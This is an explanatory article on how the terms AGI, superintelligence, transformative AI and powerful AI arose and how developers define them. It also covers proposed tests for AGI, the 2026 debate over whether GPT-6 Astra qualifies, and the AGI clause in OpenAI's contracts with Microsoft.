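# How AI developers describe AGI, superintelligence and the risks of building them

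## What AGI, superintelligence and related terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, say they are working towards such systems, though they do not all use the same names for them. Several of their leaders say these systems could do enormous harm.

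AGI, superintelligence and related terms have no authoritative definitions. A mathematician, a few AI researchers, a philosopher and a grant-maker brought them into use over about fifty years, each with a different problem in mind. People therefore disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reported that by 2024 some prominent computer scientists held that large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, had achieved it. Other scientists doubted that general intelligence exists at all. Since 29 September 2026, the executive branch of the United States government has used "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalised words, for everything that the law calls artificial intelligence, which is far broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence" as one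 word.

### The ultraintelligent machine

The oldest of these terms, "ultraintelligent machine", has mostly dropped out of use, but the later ones owe a good deal to it. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every mathematician at mathematics but wrote poor history would not meet this definition.

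Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of a "singularity" to this paper. The term refers to a point after which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

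### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried that new technologies would set off an arms race too fast for diplomats to stop. He argued that human beings had always limited the speed of arms production, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove this limit. He therefore defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. He added that the systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

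Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term came into circulation separately a few years later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to the alternatives. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), appeared at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date and presented the phrase as a new name for a body of work that had lacked one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

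Goertzel had two objections to the older label "strong AI". It implied that all existing AI was "weak", which seemed rude to the builders of a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue. It also had a fixed meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a computer program can literally have a mind. The term AGI describes what a system can do, so a person can accept that a machine is an AGI while denying that it has any experiences.

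Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else's research was trivial. Some of that narrower work, such as research on game-playing, later helped to advance more general AI.

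Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problem, because every real intelligence is better at some tasks than at others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. The meaning of AGI has also changed over time. Gubrud's AGI could run a factory, but Mitchell observes that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, the usual definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, follows this later usage. It describes AGI as automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. That requires much more than matching an ordinary person, and how to test for such abilities is also disputed.

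### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to settle the meaning of "superintelligence". His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before 2000, described an intellect that would far outdo the cleverest people in "practically every field", including social skills and wisdom as well as science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that people now quote, which covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains".

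The two definitions are similar, but the older one is more explicit about which humans the system is compared with. The newer one refers only to "humans", so it could include a system that outperforms people on average but loses to the best specialists, which the older one rules out. Both resemble Good's ultraintelligent machine, with "practically" and "virtually" added so that one odd human talent does not disqualify a system. Neither depends on how the intellect works or what its goals are, so a superintelligence could be helpful, hostile or indifferent.

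### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was deciding how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should spend money on AI, so he based the definition on how much the technology would change people's lives rather than on whether it resembled a human mind.

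He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a longer definition that an AI technology could meet in any of three ways:

- It could fulfil all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of total world wages, at roughly what human workers cost.
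- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He meant the term to be looser than AGI or superintelligence because he thought an upheaval could come about in many ways, several of which did not require a machine to copy most of what a brain does.

Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI misunderstood it (*What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*). Everyday usage is probably part of the reason, since people also call smartphones transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions then in use and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. One was based on "radical changes" to welfare, wealth or power but didn't specify how much change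 counts as radical.

### How the terms come apart

AI can be transformative without being AGI. Suppose that a company builds a system only for materials science, which reads the literature, proposes new compounds and designs the experiments to test them. If its discoveries made energy so cheap that economies changed as much as they did with the steam engine, it would be transformative AI, but it would not be AGI because it could not do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract or planning a holiday. Karnofsky gives a similar example of systems that speed up particular areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere.

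Suppose another company builds a system that can do any desk job about as well as a competent employee, but no better. This is AGI by most definitions, but it is not a superintelligence. It may not be transformative either, at least for a while. If an hour of its work costs more than an hour of a person's, few employers will want it, and it does not meet Karnofsky's condition about cost.

The second case may be hard to separate from superhuman capability. Gubrud pointed out that a machine with merely human intelligence would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He concluded that reproducing human intelligence probably already means surpassing human capability. AI may also never match people evenly across tasks. According to the educational website AISafety.info, AI's strengths and weaknesses are very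 different from a person's, so by the time a system reaches human level at its worst task, it will probably be far beyond human level at some others. On that view, "human-level" describes a wide and uneven stretch of progress, and two observers can disagree about whether the same system is human-level.

### Recursive self-improvement

Many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, mainly because of an argument that goes back to Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control,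 a condition that popular quotations often omit. The process is now called recursive self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a lower starting point than Good did, arguing that human-level AI is enough to lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The starting point could be lower still, since METR notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research. AISafety.info uses the term "seed AI" for a system with just enough programming skill to start the process, whatever its other abilities.

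Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is more than the argument establishes. Self-improvement can continue but slow down if improvements get harder to find faster than the AI systems get better at research. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If each further improvement requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the steps take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, and the process accelerates. If each requires three times as much work, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and it slows down. Chips and experiments that take a fixed time to run would add further delays. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a good reason to think that the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be short, but a weaker reason to think that it must be.

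### Which developer uses which word

| Developer | Main word for the systems it aims to build |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, and increasingly superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | AGI |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI |
| Meta | Superintelligence |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence |
| xAI | AGI |
| DeepSeek | AGI |

The table shows the term each company usually uses, though people within a company do not always use the same one. OpenAI used "AGI" in its 2018 charter, but its leaders published proposals for governing "superintelligence" in 2023. Anthropic uses "powerful AI", the least familiar term in the table, to mean a future system that has a stated list of abilities. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

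### Where developers write about future systems

Developers discuss these systems and their dangers in several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and who reads them.

- Essays by chief executives, in which one person sets out what the technology may bring. These have no fixed form and often contain the boldest predictions.
- Charters, which state a company's purpose. OpenAI's defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
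- Safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one calls for.
- System cards, which accompany the release of a model and report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call them model cards.
- Risk reports, in which a developer argues for an overall judgment of how much danger its systems pose.
- Testimony, where executives answer questions from legislators.
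- Securities filings, in which companies with public investors, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, describe what could go wrong for the business.

Joint statements are rarer. AI executives and academics signed the best-known one in May 2023. It is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

The terms in the table appear mostly in the essays and charters. System cards describe existing models and generally discuss particular abilities, such as whether the model can help someone plan a biological weapon. METR, for example, cites OpenAI's card for o1, a 2024 model, as evidence about that ability. A search of system cards for "AGI" or "superintelligence" may find little, even where the developer is describing the dangers it associates with both.

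## How definitions of AGI are turned into tests

A test for AGI has to specify which tasks to set, which people to compare the system with, and how many of the tasks it may fail. Most definitions leave at least one of these open. As Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all compare AGI with "humans", which could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. A typical adult can't translate Korean, for example, so a machine needs no skill to match one, but it has to be very good to match a professional translator.

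### OpenAI's Charter

The definition in OpenAI's 2018 Charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A test based on this definition would cover paid work and compare the system with, presumably, the people who do that work now. To pass, the system would have to outperform them at most of it.

"Most" in OpenAI's definition could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all office work and nothing else, in an economy where office workers put in 45% of the hours and earn 60% of the wages. The system is AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions, takes OpenAI's closure of its robotics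 division in 2021 as a sign that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work.

Morris and colleagues liked that the Charter defines AGI by what a system achieves and not how it works, but they had two objections. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law that kept AI out of medicine could stop a machine from counting as AGI even if it diagnosed patients better than any doctor.

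Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that puts a number on "most", although it is meant for transformative AI rather than AGI. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer hires it. By this test, transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass in 50% of jobs, weighted by money. The test is much clearer than the Charter, but it would be very hard to run on more than a small sample of jobs.

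The Charter's definition was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale for tracking its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages, and PYMNTS gives some details of what each one involves:

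1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can come up with innovations.
5. Organizations can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI believed at the time that it was at the first stage and close to the second. Axios described the stages as levels of AGI, but none of them is called AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale.

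Stage 2 compares the system with one educated person, while stage 5 compares it with a whole organisation, which can do things that no individual can. The last stage therefore looks closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI. The order of the stages is doubtful, since a system might help to prove a new theorem before anyone could trust it with an errand lasting several days. As reported, each stage is a short description of a kind of work, so a developer would still have to decide what counts as passing.

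### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on its performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (the range of tasks on which it performs that well). The two ratings form a grid, for which they gave examples in 2023.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
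| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Level 0 is for things that involve no AI, such as a calculator. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, for instance, ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but its mathematics, grasp of facts and most other abilities were only Emerging, so Morris and colleagues called it an Emerging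 AGI.

The standard for a "Competent" general intelligence is higher than the name suggests. Hardly any person would meet it, because it requires most skills. Someone who programs as well as the median programmer probably can't also draft contracts like the median lawyer and translate like the median translator.

Morris and colleagues define superintelligence as a general system at level 5, which does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. They add that it might have abilities people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. Their bar is lower than Bostrom's in one respect, because a system that beat the best human at every task by a small margin would reach level 5, while Bostrom requires a mind that "greatly exceeds" human performance.

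The grid is useful for comparing other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at Exceptional. They think Competent best matches many others, including Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI were describing the Emerging level, three levels below the Charter's definition.

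However, the grid is unfinished as a test. Morris and colleagues did not choose a set of tasks or say what share a system must pass, except that it would probably be very high but below 100%. They thought a benchmark would have to keep growing, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since that only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

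Having only two columns is also a problem, because a system that can do forty kinds of office work is not really narrow but may not be general either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these degrees depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The missing benchmark is the more serious gap, and it remained three years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels paper, concludes that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition or reliably compare AI with people.

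### Amodei's list for powerful AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the properties of "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
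- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The resources used to train it are enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei compares the system with some of the most accomplished people alive, so his bar is far above Competent AGI and probably at least Exceptional. Some of the conditions on his list are easy to check, such as whether a model can use a mouse. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is much harder to check, partly because laureates win for particular discoveries rather than for scores on a common test, and partly because there are no Nobel Prizes in programming or mathematics. The number of copies depends on chips as well as on the model, so the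 same model could meet that condition in one company's data centres but not in another's.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to turn a definition into a test. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To specify what that involves, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it to some extent. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They weighted the remaining ten equally, at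 10 points each.

Many of the questions are easy for a person. One asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A system that gets all 100 points is AGI. These are the scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
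| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
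| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57 in total despite getting zero for storing memories. If you told it your shopping list on Monday, it could not recall it on Tuesday unless someone supplied the list again. A high total could hide the same gap. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage would score 90, the same as a system with 9 out of 10 in everything. The first system would have a kind of amnesia, while the second would be close to a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues give the amnesia example themselves, and they recommend reporting a system's scores on all ten abilities, not just the total.

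If the weakest ability decided the score instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%, although GPT-4 has a zero in four abilities and GPT-5 in only one. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its total would go from 57 to 60, but its weakest-ability score would jump from 0% to 30%. This score reflects the gap in memory but not progress in other abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. He expresses each ability as a percentage, *s*, and combines the ten with a formula called a generalised mean:

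((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, for which you multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, and when *p* is very negative the result is close to the weakest score. With just two abilities, at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%. Fourati's own measure takes the average of the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than in the table above.)

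Fourati's score of 16% for GPT-5 depends on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have been just as reasonable and would have given a score of about 8%. The 24% depends partly on the same choice. He argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. That is weak support, since there is no reason a percentage on one test should mean the same as a percentage on another.

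The choice between these methods does not affect which systems count as AGI, because a system gets 100% on any of them only if it has full marks in every ability. But the method and the weights both affect claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would get 44 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

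The bar of 100 is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it stands for someone who has mastered everything in the test, not for anyone with a college degree. The examples are specific to English. The test is a list of tasks that people mark by hand, so two graders could give the same system different scores, but a developer can't just train a model on a fixed set of answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by doing well on a convenient selection. It adds that adapting the tests to AI and weighting them involved further choices, which Hendrycks and colleagues should disclose.

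### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Much of the argument since then has been about one test, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds.

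ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Astra's two very different scores to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. On the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long conversations, and it scored 99.9%. In a run on this harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

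OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, or reached the top of the scale, and cited the 99.9%. Many reports compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI was unhappy with the official harness before Astra came out. In July, it showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

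OpenAI's position has some merit, because people playing a game don't forget their train of thought after each move. Astra's results also suggest that keeping track of earlier work was the main obstacle. Its score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, but on the Provider Adapter it was never below 96.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

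When ARC Prize launched its test, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI. It later called Astra a major milestone, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

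On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But in his first reaction, quoted by gleem in the physics forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called the model, Astra, impressive and said that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

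Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both Huang and Marcus. It says Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but now argues from the ten requirements of a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. That complaint about the bet is fair, but it does not answer his objection to Huang, who had not said what he meant by AGI.

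Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. In the table below, the verdicts for Brockman and ARC Prize are their own stated views, and the rest are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI, or the equivalent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI; not shown | It would take a count of the economically valuable work that Astra does better than people |
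| OpenAI's five stages | Stage 3, perhaps 4 | OpenAI says that it has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics |
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | There is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare it with skilled adults |
| Powerful AI | Probably not | It would have to surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for weeks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not unless it can store new long-term memories | A zero in one ability limits the total to 90 |
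| ARC Prize | Not claimed | The games cover only some of the skills that people can acquire |

Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition depends heavily on whether physical work counts. Astra operates through a computer and can't lay bricks or bathe a patient, so including such work would make "most" much harder to reach. The Levels verdict is the most borderline. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, described the models of June 2026 as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Astra came out three months later and is clearly stronger, but its published results are mostly in areas such as mathematics, programming and computer use, where AI was already good.

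Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether Astra counts as AGI could depend on its memory. The Provider Adapter helps Astra remember what it has done during a game, which is different from learning something and still knowing it days later. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortion" for cases where a strength makes up for a weakness. Their main example is giving a model a huge amount of text to work with because it can't form lasting memories.

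### Whether AGI can be defined at all

Some people think these disagreements have no solution because there is nothing to define. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. She considers AGI little more than a good marketing slogan. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, objects to the tests. He thinks IQ tests and similar assessments mainly reflect what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that would have been beyond almost anyone a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

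Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC in January 2026 that AI had already surpassed humans by some definitions of AGI (Tech Newsday, *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude could write code about as well as many of the company's engineers, but it still couldn't do many things that people can. She concluded that the idea of AGI was "maybe not wrong, but just outdated".

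Others think the question is a distraction, whether or not it has an answer. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues this in its title. The definitions it collects range from intelligence about as flexible and reliable as a human's to AI that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that he doesn't think it matters whether models are generally intelligent. A company deciding whether to use a model needs to know if it can do a particular job, and at what price.

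Gopnik's argument is a good reason to distrust a single number, but it applies less to a list of separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues can report that a model is excellent at mathematics and has no long-term memory without assuming that one underlying quantity explains both. Lupyan's point is harder to answer. A test built around a well-educated adult, with questions in English about the Congress of Vienna, reflects what some cultures think is worth knowing. It is therefore a poor measure of intelligence in the abstract, though it can still show whether a machine can do what such an adult does.

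The Levels grid and the ten abilities were meant to capture the mismatch that Daniela Amodei describes. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's mix of levels, so that people can see that it is, say, Expert at programming and Emerging at something else. Morris defends the approach as practical. *From AGI to ASI* goes further and treats intelligence as a continuum, on which the exact position of AGI matters little as long as superintelligence is far above it.

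Detailed descriptions of a model work for researchers, but they are less useful to anyone who needs a yes or no answer. A contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives has to set a threshold, and the two sides may have a lot of money depending on that threshold.

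## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Journalists call these provisions the AGI clause. By October 2025, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). For most of the period up to then, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newest technology by declaring that it was AGI.

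### How the clause worked

In July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a joint plan to build computing systems for developing AGI. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Its solution, which it announced that month, was to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

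Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to sell products based on its models. It later received a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. But according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's website stated that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". If the board had declared OpenAI's next model to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models but would have had no right to the new one, which OpenAI could have sold to Microsoft's own customers.

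Microsoft might not have been able to build a replacement either. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

The 2019 contract became public only through the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*). This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and it left the same questions open, including whether "most" refers to hours or wages and whether physical work counts. Only OpenAI's board could settle them. Microsoft could presumably have sued, but a court would have had to decide what the definition meant.

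### The $100 billion threshold

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a test for what they called "Sufficient AGI". The Information described it in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI's early investors could receive profits only up to a cap. Under the test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate all the profits these investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder puts Microsoft's share at $92 billion. The same figure appears in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which became public in court (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

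The system only had to be capable of generating $100 billion in profits, although some summaries, such as Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, put the threshold at the point when AI "generates" them. The threshold could therefore be reached much earlier, but it was also harder to apply, because somebody would have to forecast what the system could earn, which depends on prices, running costs and competitors. OpenAI's board would make the decision, but Microsoft had to approve the method, so it could delay a declaration, which it could not do under the 2019 definition.

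It is unclear whether the profit test replaced that definition. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only" when its systems could earn this much, while The Decoder later described the test as an addition. If it was an addition, the board may still have been able to declare AGI under the older wording without Microsoft's agreement.

The test measures how much money a system could make for OpenAI, not how many kinds of work it can do, how well it does them compared with people, or whether it can work on its own. A system that designed very profitable drugs and could do nothing else might pass, while one that could do every office job might fail if several companies had equally good systems and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running them. The threshold had also risen by mid-2025, so the same system could have qualified as AGI in 2023 but not two years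 later.

Creative Collaboration's *What is AGI?* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, objects that the threshold "conflates commercial success with cognitive capability". That is right if the threshold is meant to define intelligence, but it makes more sense as a payout rule, which is how the newsletter Tech Trenches describes it. The investors had agreed to a maximum return, and the test was meant to stop OpenAI from cutting them off before its technology could generate that return. The protection was incomplete because Microsoft's exclusive rights could end before it had received the money.

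### Effects on what OpenAI published

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. In a footnote to the term "AGI", he wrote that OpenAI did not intend to "alter or interpret the definitions and processes" that governed its relationship with Microsoft. He said the footnote seemed silly, but that he had included it because some journalists would otherwise write something silly to get clicks.

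A better reason to include the footnote was that, without it, someone could have cited the essay as evidence of what OpenAI took "AGI" to mean. The essay describes AGI as reaching human level in many fields, which is much easier than meeting the contract's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

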